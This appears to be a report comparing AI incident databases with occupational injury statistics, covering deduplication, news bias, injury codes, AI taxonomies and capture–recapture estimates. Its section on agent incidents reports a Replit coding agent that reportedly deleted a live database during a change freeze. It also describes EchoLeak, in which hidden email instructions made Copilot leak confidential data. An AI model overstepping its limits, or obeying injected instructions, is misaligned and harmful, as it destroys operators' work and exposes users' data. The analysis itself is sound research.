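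To combine the three databases, Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number. They then used a language model to discard OECD AIM events that involved no actual harm or in which AI played no causal role. Next, software looked for records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other. It scored similarity from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to texts that shared unusual words. The threshold was only 0.2, so the software proposed many doubtful matches. A language model then grouped these candidates into incidents. It treated lawsuits and investigations as part of the original event, but counted separate occurrences of the same kind, and similar harms by different actors, as different incidents.

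The researchers gave more protection to entries that human editors had chosen. The model could not merge two AIID or AIAAIC records at this stage and instead had to compare them as a pair. If it judged them the same, two further runs checked the pair without seeing the first answer, and the majority of the three decided.

The instructions required the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". A later reader can spot and remove a duplicate, but may never notice that two wrongful arrests were merged into one. This rule is sensible for an archive, but it raises the total, so a statistician who wants a rate would do better to estimate both kinds of error from a hand-checked sample.

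Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much AI harm goes unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That may be true of the total for a given year, but duplicates can still distort trends, because they can increase when the press becomes more interested, even if no more people are harmed.

### What the news selects

Mengesha and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, a chatbot in the United States gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media, and the company issues a statement. In the second, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Incident databases will almost certainly include the first case and miss the second, though the second may harm far more people.

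*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that reach the media, almost all from reports in English. Contributors' interests and spare time therefore affect the data. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when time ran out, so the number of reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of the attention it received.

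AIID also adds some incidents years after they were reported in the news. In September 2026 its newest entries included two cases of American police officers who used number-plate readers to track women. A local television station had reported one of these cases in October 2022. AIID's count for 2022 was therefore still changing four years later, and its counts for recent years may be too low until contributors add the missing incidents.

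OECD AIM covers many more outlets and does not depend on volunteers' spare time, but it can find only stories that journalists publish and Event Registry tags as AI. If a story about refused benefit claims never mentions an algorithm, the software will probably miss it. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that AI companies and other firms using AI had reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents in their American securities filings.

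### Learning from failures

Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database (AIID), wanted to "discover and learn from the mistakes of the past", and took aviation as his model. AIID's *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits decades of better safety systems and training with an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, and attributes much of the industry's growing safety to its shared accident records. AIID's founders did not set out to measure how often AI does harm. For learning from failures, one good account is more useful than a complete count, and it makes sense to group a thousand similar cases under one heading.

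The OECD has a different aim, which is to give policymakers evidence in real time through OECD AIM. It acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of the world's incidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the data into 14 themes and describes the trends as patterns of media coverage. That is a fair description of what the numbers measure, but it is easy to forget when someone copies a chart of a rising trend into a presentation.

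Richards and colleagues accept that AIID has fallen short of its original aim. It contains mostly news stories, which rarely explain what went wrong inside a system, whereas aviation databases contain detailed findings by specialist investigators. They examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. AIID had asked developers and users of AI systems for their own accounts, but 97 percent of the reports that editors had tagged as responses did not meet the database's definition of one. The researchers mention an exception outside the database. Official investigators published detailed findings about the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle, which allowed a study of the crash to identify 24 sources of risk.

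The criticism is convincing for an engineer who wants to know which component failed. It matters less to a product manager who only needs to know that lawyers file invented citations or that a chatbot on an eating-disorder helpline advised callers to diet. But relying on news reports limits the databases even for that purpose, because they can't teach the product manager about a credit-scoring failure that no journalist reported.

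Richards and colleagues propose using AIID to study how people and institutions react to harm. The New Jersey high school case, for example, has 21 tagged responses. They show that parents organised meetings, the principal promised to raise awareness, the police could not recover the images, and lawmakers took up the issue.

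## Injury codes and AI taxonomies: recording how a harm happened

Once a clerk or an editor has decided that an event counts, someone has to describe it in a form that a computer can sort. A hospital might report that a patient slipped and a nurse strained her back trying to catch the patient. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects about 300,000 such descriptions a year (Measure, 2017, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*), too many for anyone to read just to find out how many nurses hurt their backs. So the Bureau gives each injury a set of numeric codes.

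### Five codes for one injury

The Bureau released its Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System in 1992 and has since made two major revisions. The current version, 3.01, applies to injuries from 2023 onwards, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*. The table below shows the five codes for the nurse and for a factory worker who lost a finger when a stamping machine caught her clothing. The definitions and the factory example come from the Bureau's methods handbook, *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. The code numbers are from version 2.01, which the Bureau used for 2011 to 2022.

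| Code | What it records | Factory worker | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | The physical injury or illness | Amputation (1311) | Strain (1233) |
| Part of body | Where the injury is | Finger (4420) | Lower back (322) |
| Event | How the injury came about | Caught in running machinery (6410) | Overexertion in catching (7143) |
| Primary source | The object, substance or movement that inflicted it | Press (3560) | Patient (574) |
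| Secondary source | Anything else that contributed | Clothing (9110) | None |

The codes are nested. Event codes that start with 7 cover overexertion, and 7143 covers overexertion in catching, so an analyst can count at either level. A coder with a vague description can choose a general code instead of guessing at a precise one. Some codes also limit which others can be used with them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment*, which accompanied a 2020 draft of the current version, gives the example of concussion, which must be coded with the brain as the body part. A computer can enforce such rules and catch some errors before they reach the statistics.

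Many injuries involve more than one event. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Event or Exposure* (2012) sets out the order of precedence in version 2.01: violence, transportation incidents, fires and explosions, falls and trips, exposure to harmful substances, contact with objects, and overexertion. Coders had to pick the event that came first in that list. If the nurse had strained her back and then fallen with the patient, her injury would have counted as a fall. If a van crashed and caught fire, the driver's burns would have counted under transportation. The rule helps coders reach the same answer, but the total for overexertion leaves out cases that also involved a fall. The 2020 draft extended the use of precedence to the nature of the injury, among other things.

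The event code records neither blame nor the reason for an injury. The factory worker's injury would get code 6410 whether her employer had removed a guard to speed up production, nobody had trained her, or she had ignored a rule about loose sleeves. The survey asks employers what the worker was doing, what happened, what the injury was, and what object or substance directly harmed her, but not why it happened. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics rules for version 2.01, coders treat injuries from normal work tasks as accidental unless they have information to the contrary.

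Injury codes leave out blame for good reasons. The employer writes the description and is unlikely to report its own fault reliably. People also usually agree on the basic facts, such as that a press injured a finger, even when they dispute who was at fault. The drawback is that inspectors can use a count of press amputations to choose which type of machine to examine, but not to tell whether the remedy is a guard, better training or a slower production line. That requires investigating individual accidents.

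### How often coders agree

Even experts often disagree about codes. When the Bureau asked a group of its regional experts to code 1,000 cases, any two of them chose the same code only 70.4 percent of the time on average. Measure reports this while discussing job titles such as "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two occupation codes, so the figure may not hold for injury codes.

The disagreement between experts still gives a minimum error rate. When two experts choose different codes, at least one is wrong. They disagreed in 29.6 percent of comparisons, so the average expert must have been wrong at least half that often, or 14.8 percent of the time. The true rate is higher if experts sometimes agreed on a wrong code.

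The Bureau began using software for some of this work with the 2014 data, when it coded just over a quarter of occupations automatically. By 2017 it was on course to code nearly half of the 2016 data this way, excluding secondary sources. The software used the words and pairs of words in each description to calculate a probability for every possible code, then assigned the most probable one. The Bureau could also set a probability threshold and leave cases below it to people. Its staff have instructions to check every automatic code.

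Earlier research by Measure suggested that software could assign all the codes about as accurately as people, or better, though it made many errors. Measure then built a neural network to reduce those errors. It processes words letter by letter because employers misspell and abbreviate, and it predicts all the codes together because they are related. For example, a strain is more likely to affect the back than an eye.

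The design of the Bureau's test matters as much as the software. Staff took 1,000 cases from 2011, hid the original codes, and gave each case to three experts in different regions. Experts in the national office then settled any disagreements and concluded that two of the cases could not be coded reliably for occupation. Without a sample like this, a developer could measure only how well the software reproduces earlier coders' decisions, including their mistakes.

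The Bureau also had about 1.3 million coded cases to train its software on, roughly 90 times the number of entries in OECD AIM in spring 2026. Modern language models like those behind OECD AIM can assign labels without being trained on coded cases, but their users still need an independently coded sample to find out which kinds of incident the models tend to mislabel.

### A column for back injuries

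The nurse's strained back is a musculoskeletal disorder, a category that includes lifting strains and damage from repeated movements, such as carpal tunnel syndrome. OSHA has changed its position several times on whether employers should mark these cases in their logs.

Until the end of 2001, the log had a column for disorders caused by repeated trauma. Rules that OSHA issued in January 2001 included a column for musculoskeletal disorders in general. OSHA postponed this column before employers had to use it, then dropped it in 2003, saying it would add little to national statistics or prevention. OSHA proposed the column again in 2010 but withdrew the proposal in January 2011, saying it wanted to hear more from small businesses. The column was contested partly because many employers suspected that better figures on these disorders would lead to another ergonomics rule like the one Congress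 had repealed in March 2001.

Even without the column, employers had to record the nurse's injury if it met the usual tests, and the Bureau could identify it as a musculoskeletal disorder from its own nature and event codes. Supporters of the column therefore overstated their case slightly when they argued that nobody can track a harm that has no code. But for a long time, the Bureau's regular national figures gave these details only for cases with days away from work. If the hospital had put the nurse on light duties the next morning, the figures would have included her injury without showing that it was to her back.

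The Bureau has since closed part of this gap. Since 2021, its estimates have included the circumstances of cases that involved only restricted work or a job transfer, according to the National Safety Council's *Pedestrian Vehicle Incidents*. Injuries that needed only medical treatment still get no codes for their circumstances. A safety committee that wants to know how many of its hospital's nurses have hurt their backs has to read the log line by line.

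### Finding workers in AI databases

Researchers studying how AI harms workers have much the same problem. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched OECD AIM and AIID in August 2024, focusing on the United States.

OECD AIM had one relevant label, "workers", in its list of affected groups. It applied to 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. The label covered people whose jobs AI had changed or replaced, and people under pressure to build AI systems. The monitor had marked 35 percent of the workers' incidents as future threats, compared with 25 percent of incidents overall, so the total of 600 mixes harm that workers had suffered with harm that somebody feared. That share was 70 percent in arts, entertainment and recreation. Ledford suspects that the news over-represents this sector, and the 2023 Hollywood strikes did attract a lot of coverage.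 The OECD changed its classification software three months after Ledford's search, so the labels may be better now.

AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their news reports for terms such as "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death". The search matched 126 incidents. After reading the reports, Ledford judged that 57 of these incidents involved harm or risk to workers from AI in the workplace.

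Keywords are a poor substitute for a code. "Scheduling" matched six incidents, all relevant, but missed the other 51. "Compensation" matched 33, but only 11 were relevant because many articles used the word for settlements with consumers. The figure of 57 also depends on Ledford's decisions about what to count, such as excluding errors in unemployment benefits but including the unauthorised use of an actor's likeness. Another researcher could reasonably decide otherwise, and anyone updating the figure has to do the reading again.

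### Labels for harm and labels for cause

AIID does have detailed labels for other purposes. It hosts several taxonomies because its founder expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues sort these taxonomies into those that describe the harm and those that describe its cause.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed a framework for classifying harm. It separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. The framework is closest to the nature code in the injury system, but it is harder to apply. A coder can check whether a worker has lost a finger, but Paeth and colleagues explain that it can be difficult to know whether an intangible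 harm happened or merely could have. CSET's team repeatedly revised its definitions and examples to make annotators more consistent. The revisions reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators brought their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers the technical causes of AI incidents. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong, and marks each answer as "known" or "potential". The annotator also keeps the relevant passage from the news report and a reason for the label. If a newspaper reports that a face-recognition system led police to the wrong man, the annotator can mark the system's goal as known. The explanation that its training data included too few faces like his is only potential, unless someone has examined it. Later annotators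 can upgrade the label if an investigation confirms the suspicion, or downgrade it. Under the American injury codes, a coder who is unsure can choose a less specific code but cannot mark a specific one as a guess.

GMF has a narrower scope than AIID because it covers only technical failures. A program that makes a convincing fake video for a fraudster has worked as its developer intended, so there is no technical failure to record.

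MIT's causal taxonomy is much simpler. It records which entity caused the harm (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the cause arose before or after deployment. Its designers meant it for risks, but MIT's AI Incident Tracker now applies it to incidents too. The OECD's reporting framework distinguishes between AI systems that directly caused a harm and those that contributed to it. Assigning any label of this kind requires tracing a particular harm to a particular cause, which is impossible from a single record for some diseases, including many cancers.

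In 2024 AIID held more than 750 incidents. The CSET taxonomy covered 214 of them and GMF covered 188, each little more than a quarter of the database. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that none of AIID's taxonomies covered the whole database. A chart based on the labelled incidents may therefore partly reflect which ones annotators happened to label. The Bureau avoids this by coding every case in the categories it has chosen to detail, using only five codes for each injury.

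Taxonomies also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its system about once a decade and marks a break in the data. It advises against comparing the circumstances of injuries before and after 2011, and its second revision caused another break in 2023. Users can still lose track of these changes. The National Safety Council describes the non-fatal figures for 2023 and 2024 as still using the old categories, whereas the Bureau says the change took effect in 2023 for both fatal and non-fatal injuries.

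An AI database might need to be revised every two or three years. It would be sensible to keep the information that dates fastest, such as the type of model, in a separate field so that editors could update it without changing the record of who was hurt and how.

### What it takes to find a cause

News reports seldom contain enough evidence for a detailed cause label. AIID records the cause of one incident, in which a chatbot insulted minorities, as "distributional bias", which suggests a problem with the data. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that fuller information could show, for instance, whether the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers were at fault.

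They propose a scheme for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. The scheme has three groups of causes. System factors come from the agent's development and include its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation and include vague requests and web pages with malicious text. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The researchers use these cognitive terms only to describe behaviour and do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

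The three groups form a chain, with the cognitive error closest to the harm. If an agent sends a customer's private details to a stranger because of instructions hidden on a web page, the malicious page is a contextual factor and the lack of a filter is a system factor. A developer can add the filter, and the customer's employer can block the page. Each factor suggests a remedy, which the injury system's event code does not.

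It also needs far more information. The researchers tried it on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, they could not establish whether Copilot had misidentified the hidden commands as its user's request or had identified them correctly and followed them anyway. An investigator would need the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its outputs to find out, and companies may not keep these for long. In 2025 Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. People often report AI incidents months after they happen, when the evidence for a cause may already have been deleted.

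*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) took a more modest approach, using labels that public sources can usually support. Its 487 records run from 2022 to early September 2026. One label gives the AI's causal role: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a human acted on its output, or someone merely elicited a response. A separate label shows whether a real party suffered harm. When a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, the registry recorded realised harm. It recorded EchoLeak as a demonstration, because no source documented harm to a customer.

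The label for harm is essential because only 184 of the registry's 487 records, or 38 percent, involve realised harm. Most of the others are flaws that researchers found and reported, or demonstrations of what an attacker could do. Treating every record as a harm would overstate the number of harms by a factor of about 2.6.

The registry's team considered the AI's role debatable in 113 records and calculated how much those doubts could affect the results. Among the records in which the agent acted, 33 percent involved realised harm. Reassigning the doubtful records to make that share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27 to 42 percent. This range is useful to publish even when nobody can resolve the individual cases, but it covers only the errors that the team suspected. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly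 give no figure for agreement between coders. The Bureau's experts provided a much harder test because they coded without seeing earlier answers.

The registry also shows that a scheme can include fields that the sources lack the information to fill. In 390 records the sources did not show how the safeguards had performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools was "unknown" in every record. The team at least recorded these gaps as missing and left the fields out of its analysis. The team's employer sells security products for AI agents, which the paper acknowledges as a conflict of interest in choosing and labelling the cases.

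### One pedestrian and two cars

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise said that its software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side, so the taxi had pulled over instead of staying where it was.

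A pedestrian who is not at work does not belong in an employer's log. The table shows roughly how coders could have classified the case under the injury system, GMF and MIT's causal taxonomy if the pedestrian had been a courier delivering a parcel on foot.

| | Injury system | GMF | MIT causal taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely labels | Serious injuries, probably to several parts of the body; pedestrian struck by a vehicle; a car as the source | Goal: driving without a human. Failure: the software misjudged the type of collision | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
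| What it keeps | The injury, and possibly both cars | The technical failure, and how certain it is | The AI's involvement and the lack of intent |
| What it loses | The decision to pull over | The injury and the human driver | The injury, the human driver and the reason |

The injury codes would group the courier with other pedestrians hit by vehicles, a category that includes 369 deaths at work in 2024, according to the National Safety Council. That allows comparison, which the AI schemes do not. A coder could also record both cars, one as the primary source and the other as the secondary source, but might struggle to decide which was which. The Bureau's 2020 draft added codes for self-driving vehicles, so a coder may now be able to mark the taxi as self-driving. But the dragging, the part the software got wrong, would be recorded only as part of the general event of a pedestrian struck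 by a vehicle.

Under MIT's taxonomy, the coder must name either the AI or a human as the entity, so the record omits either the driver who hit the woman first or the driverless car that dragged her. Both choices are defensible, so two careful coders could disagree without either making a mistake. The OECD's distinction works better if the coder splits the event. The taxi had no part in the first impact, was the direct cause of the dragging, and was a contributing factor in her injuries as a whole.

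Ezell and colleagues' scheme can record most of this incident, although they designed it for agents based on language models. The human-driven car would be a contextual factor. The taxi detected a collision but misclassified it, which they would probably call an error of understanding. Neither label covers the injury, so a register would still need something like the nature and body-part codes.

The labels would also have depended on when an editor assigned them. The public did not learn about the dragging until about three weeks after the crash, when California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permits. On 3 October an editor might well have recorded that the taxi braked but could not stop in time, and listed no software failure. By late October GMF's "potential" label would have suited a suspected failure, and after the recall notice an annotator could have changed it to "known".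 The Agent Incident Registry gives each record a permanent identifier that does not depend on its classification, so its editors can correct a label without creating a new case. Someone still has to go back and check the old records, and a database that relies on volunteers may not have anyone to do it.

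## Matching records to find the injuries a system missed

A list of injuries doesn't show how many are missing from it. Researchers can find out more by comparing it with a separate list of the same injuries that someone else kept for another purpose, such as paying insurance claims. They have to compare the lists case by case, because similar totals can be misleading. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, mention that Norway's mortality register and tuberculosis register had similar totals for tuberculosis deaths. Judged against the tuberculosis register, the mortality register had missed about a third of the deaths and wrongly included about as many others.

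Matching also lets researchers estimate how many cases are on neither list. The method, capture–recapture, comes from wildlife research, where the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. Suppose a biologist marks 100 fish and releases them, then catches 50 fish and finds marks on 10. A fifth of the new catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, which would be about 500 fish. With injuries, an entry in a register serves as the mark.

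### Two lists in Sweden

Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, applied the method to Swedish injuries in 2013. Employers must report injuries to a national register, but they learn of many injuries only if the worker tells them. Workers can also claim directly from AFA, an insurer that employers' organisations and unions jointly own. The register and AFA's claims records use the same legal definition of an injury. The researchers linked the two by personal identity number and treated two reports about the same person within seven days as one injury.

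| | On AFA's list | Not on AFA's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the national register | 31,189 | 38,874 | 70,063 |
| Not in the national register | 12,886 | unknown | |
| Total | 44,075 | | |

The two lists together contain 82,949 different injuries. The register has 31,189 of the 44,075 injuries on AFA's list, or 70.8 percent. If it also has 70.8 percent of all injuries, the total is

70,063 × 44,075 ÷ 31,189 ≈ 99,010

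and about 16,060 injuries, 16 percent of the total, are on neither list. The register alone would be missing about 29,000.

Kreshpaj and colleagues give a lower figure, 13,522 unreported injuries, probably because of an arithmetic error. Their under-reporting percentages look sound, but they are shares of the estimated total, which includes the injuries that nobody reported. Multiplying each group's percentage by its *observed* injuries gives exactly 13,522, whereas multiplying by the estimated totals gives about 16,200, close to the simple calculation. The researchers also ran models that adjusted for age, sex and country of birth, but these hardly changed the results, so adjustment does not explain the gap.

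### What can go wrong with the estimate

The formula assumes that both lists cover the same people and period, that every entry is a real case, and that the researchers match the records correctly. When one of these assumptions is wrong, the estimate is usually too high, because more entries on one list lack a match on the other. If the Swedish researchers had overlooked 1,000 matches, their estimate of the total would have risen by about 3,300. They left out the self-employed and companies with fewer than ten workers because AFA was unlikely to insure them, so their injuries would probably have been missing from its list.

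The hardest assumption to defend is independence, meaning that an injury's chance of being on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. A worker who tells her supervisor about an injury probably also hears about the insurance, and a worker who tells nobody appears on neither list. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce and the estimate too low. If workers tended to report to one place and ignore the other, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

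Statisticians describe the strength of this dependence with an odds ratio. Here it is the odds that an injury is on AFA's list if it is in the register, divided by the odds if it is not. Independence means a ratio of 1. The number of injuries on neither list is

odds ratio × (38,874 × 12,886 ÷ 31,189)

or about 16,060 for a ratio of 1 and 48,200 for a ratio of 3. The three known numbers in the table are the same either way, so two lists alone cannot show which ratio is right.

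Researchers can adjust for the causes of dependence that they can measure, such as severity. Serious injuries are more likely to be on both lists. The register had 79 percent of the injuries that put someone in hospital and AFA had 84 percent, but for injuries that led to no hospital or specialist care the shares were 70 and 39 percent. Estimating each level of severity separately and adding the results gives about 16,350 missing injuries, about 300 more than before, which suggests that differences in severity had little effect on the original estimate. Researchers can't make the same adjustment for a worker's fear of her boss, because no register records it.

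Gjertsen and colleagues had a rare chance to check the method against more data. Norway's labour inspectorate recorded 171 fatal work injuries in land-based industries from 2000 to 2003, the mortality register recorded 141, and 98 deaths were in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 171 × 141 ÷ 98 ≈ 246 deaths, 32 more than the 214 in the two registers combined. The researchers then searched the records of the public welfare agency and private insurers and found 32 more deaths.

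The exact match was partly luck. Pairing the inspectorate with the welfare agency gave 265 deaths, and the confidence interval around 246 ran from 216 to 279. Even the four registers together may have missed some deaths. A model based on the three public registers estimated that 10 to 14 deaths were in none of them, and the insurers' records contained only five of these. The researchers had expected the registers to depend on each other, because the police work with the inspectorate and with the forensic doctors who fill in death certificates. They found no significant dependence, but with so few deaths, their test could easily have missed a moderate amount.

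Still, the two-list estimate was far closer to the truth than the official count of 171. The result is weaker evidence about how well the method works for sprains, which may never come to anyone's attention. Some authority always learns of a death, and the main question is whether anyone records it as work-related.

### How much the American survey misses

Two American studies matched the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, which relies on employers' logs, with workers' compensation claims. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) covered Michigan from 1999 to 2001. The researchers compared names, dates and employers in a locked room at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and checked possible matches by hand because many records had gaps or typing errors.

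The match covered injuries and illnesses that kept people off work for more than seven days. After weighting, the survey accounted for 30,800 of these cases a year, while the survey and the claims together contained 79,379, so the survey missed 61 percent of the known cases. A capture–recapture estimate raised the total to 95,033 and the share missed to 68 percent.

The study's most striking figure is less certain. Rosenman and colleagues estimated that Michigan had 869,034 work injuries and illnesses a year, or one for every five workers, rather than the official 281,567, or one for every 15. They divided the official figure by 0.324, the share of long absences that the survey had captured. This assumes that employers are as likely to leave out a cut that needs three stitches as a back injury that keeps someone at home for a month, and no one had matched the records of minor injuries to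 check.

The same study also gives a much lower total of 386,402 cases, of which the survey counted nearly three-quarters. To get this total, the researchers matched five databases by company instead of by person. They were deliberately cautious and assumed that the largest number in any database included everyone in the others. The true total could be far from either figure. The claims also included some that employers disputed, and some of those injuries may not have been work-related.

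Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, used only paid claims. They matched records from six states for 1998 to 2001, again for injuries serious enough to qualify for income benefits, which in most of these states meant more than three days off work. Between 90 and 95 percent of the linked records matched exactly on eight items, such as surname and date of injury. For the rest, software ranked the possible matches and two people judged them.

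Boden and Ozonoff also had to avoid counting injuries as missed when they happened at workplaces outside the survey's sample. The survey samples individual workplaces, but claims usually name only the firm. If a burger chain has ten restaurants in a state and the Bureau samples two, a claim from one of the other eight looks like an injury that the chain failed to report. Boden and Ozonoff used employment figures to estimate how many claims came from unsampled workplaces, and reduced the weight of the unmatched claims accordingly.

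If reporting to the two systems was independent, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in the six states, about 40 percent of the estimated total. The compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. But Boden and Ozonoff expected that an injury reported to one system was more likely to be reported to the other. The same person may handle both the survey and the claims, and some employers wrongly believe that they don't have to log an injury if the insurer won't pay for it. So they recalculated with higher odds ratios.

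| Share of injuries captured | Survey, odds ratio 1 | Survey, odds ratio 5 | Claims, odds ratio 1 | Claims, odds ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 55% | 52% | 93% | 84% |
| West Virginia | 76% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| Oregon | 56% | 45% | 77% | 61% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 53% | 75% | 61% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 37% | 67% | 45% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 53% | 65% | 52% |

Dependence between the two sources has little effect on the estimate for Washington, where the claims are nearly complete, but a large effect on the estimate for New Mexico, where neither source is close to complete. An odds ratio of 5 would raise the estimated number of injuries missing from the survey across all six states to more than 610,000.

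The differences between the states surprised Boden and Ozonoff, because the survey follows the same rules everywhere. These differences make it risky to compare states' injury rates. If workers in Minnesota and New Mexico were hurt equally often, the survey would show a rate about a quarter lower in New Mexico, based on the estimates that assume independent reporting.

In response to the criticism, Bureau official John Ruser reviewed the early matching studies in the Bureau's journal in August 2008. The Bureau then sponsored three more years of research by outside agencies and a university researcher. When the results were complete in summer 2012, it invited the researchers and other interested parties to agree on recommendations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* (2014).

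Studies of employers help explain what the matching found. Boden and Ozonoff describe a Minnesota comparison of logs and claims in which employers had left disputed claims out of their logs and had not updated early entries. Some injuries also come to light only after the employer has returned the survey. Ruser and Boden found that employers report 10 percent fewer injuries with days away from work to the survey in states where the law makes compensation claims harder to file, although the survey's rules are the same in every state. This is good evidence that the two sources depend on each other, and therefore that estimates that assume independence are too low.

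Employers gain little from logging injuries carefully and may fear that a high injury rate will bring an inspection. Workers would notice a missing benefit payment, but they have no similar reason to check the log.

### Whose injuries go missing

Official figures can misrepresent who gets hurt most when some groups' injuries are more likely to go unreported, as they were in Sweden. Kreshpaj and colleagues scored workers on job insecurity and low income, and estimated that 22.6 percent of injuries to the most precarious group were on neither list, compared with 15.0 percent for people in standard jobs. The gap appeared at every level of severity. Among injuries that led to a hospital stay, 7.3 percent were missing for precarious workers and 2.9 percent for those in standard jobs.

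This distorts comparisons between the groups. Among injuries that led to no hospital or specialist care, the national register included 62 percent of precarious workers' injuries and 72 percent of those of workers in standard jobs. If both groups had the same true injury rate, the register would show a rate about 14 percent lower for precarious workers, and an inspector who relied on it would focus on the wrong workplaces.

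Fear of losing a job does not explain all the unreported injuries. Temporary agency workers were about as likely to have unreported injuries as direct employees. Among the highest earners, who made more than twice the median income, 22 percent of injuries went unreported, about the same share as among the lowest earners. Kreshpaj and colleagues suggest that well-paid workers may be able to keep working while injured, or may lose no pay while they are off.

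For *Obscured by administrative data?* (2016), Sabbath, Boden and colleagues asked 1,568 nurses and other patient-care workers at two Boston hospitals whether they had been hurt at work in the past year, then looked up the same people in the hospitals' injury database. In the survey, 244 people said they had been injured, but only 126 appeared in the database. After adjustment for job, age and other factors, Black workers' odds of injury were 1.91 times those of white workers in the survey and 1.22 times in the database. Only the survey result was statistically significant, so a hospital relying on its own records could have concluded that it had no racial gap to investigate.

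It is less clear that Black workers' injuries were more likely to go unrecorded. Only 131 people in the study were Black, and the confidence intervals for the two odds ratios overlap widely. Sabbath and colleagues report that 16 percent of Black workers and 9 percent of white workers mentioned an injury in the survey but had none in the database. But Black workers were also more likely to mention an injury at all, 27 percent against 14 percent. In both groups, about 60 percent of the workers who mentioned an injury had none in the database. However, when the survey asked injured workers whether they had reported their injuries, 34 percent of Black workers and 25 percent of white workers said they had not. The study is a good reason to check for a racial difference in reporting, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

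Researchers who cannot link individual records can still look for places where the totals disagree. Morales, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports*, compared two official injury counts across Brazil's 5,570 municipalities for 2022 and 2023. The health system is meant to record injuries to all workers, while the social security system mainly covers those with formal jobs, so the health count should normally be higher. It was lower in 1,418 municipalities, often ones near big cities. Some of these gaps arise because the social security records give the employer's location instead of the place of the accident. The comparison gives officials a list of places to check, but it cannot show how many injuries are missing.

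### Confirming deaths one by one

The United States stopped relying on employers' reports to count deaths at work. A National Academy of Sciences report in 1987 found that the Bureau's estimates missed half of acute work-related deaths, and in response the Bureau set up the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. Its staff normally look for at least two independent documents, such as a death certificate and a compensation claim, to confirm that a death was work-related. They can therefore count a death even if the employer ignores a questionnaire. The census also includes the self-employed, whom the survey of injuries leaves out.

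The census uses overlap between records, as capture–recapture does, but to find and confirm individual cases instead of estimating a number. This gives investigators a name, a place and a cause. It is practical because the country has only about 5,000 work-related deaths a year and almost every one leaves several documents. Rosenman and colleagues wanted a similar system for injuries. Covering all 2.4 million cases a year would be far more expensive, but covering a few severe and well-documented kinds, such as amputations, might be affordable.

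Combining sources also requires a single definition of what to count. All four Norwegian registers used the term "occupational accident", but the mortality register left out homicides and the welfare agency accepted some suicides. The American census includes both homicides and suicides.

### The overlap between AI databases

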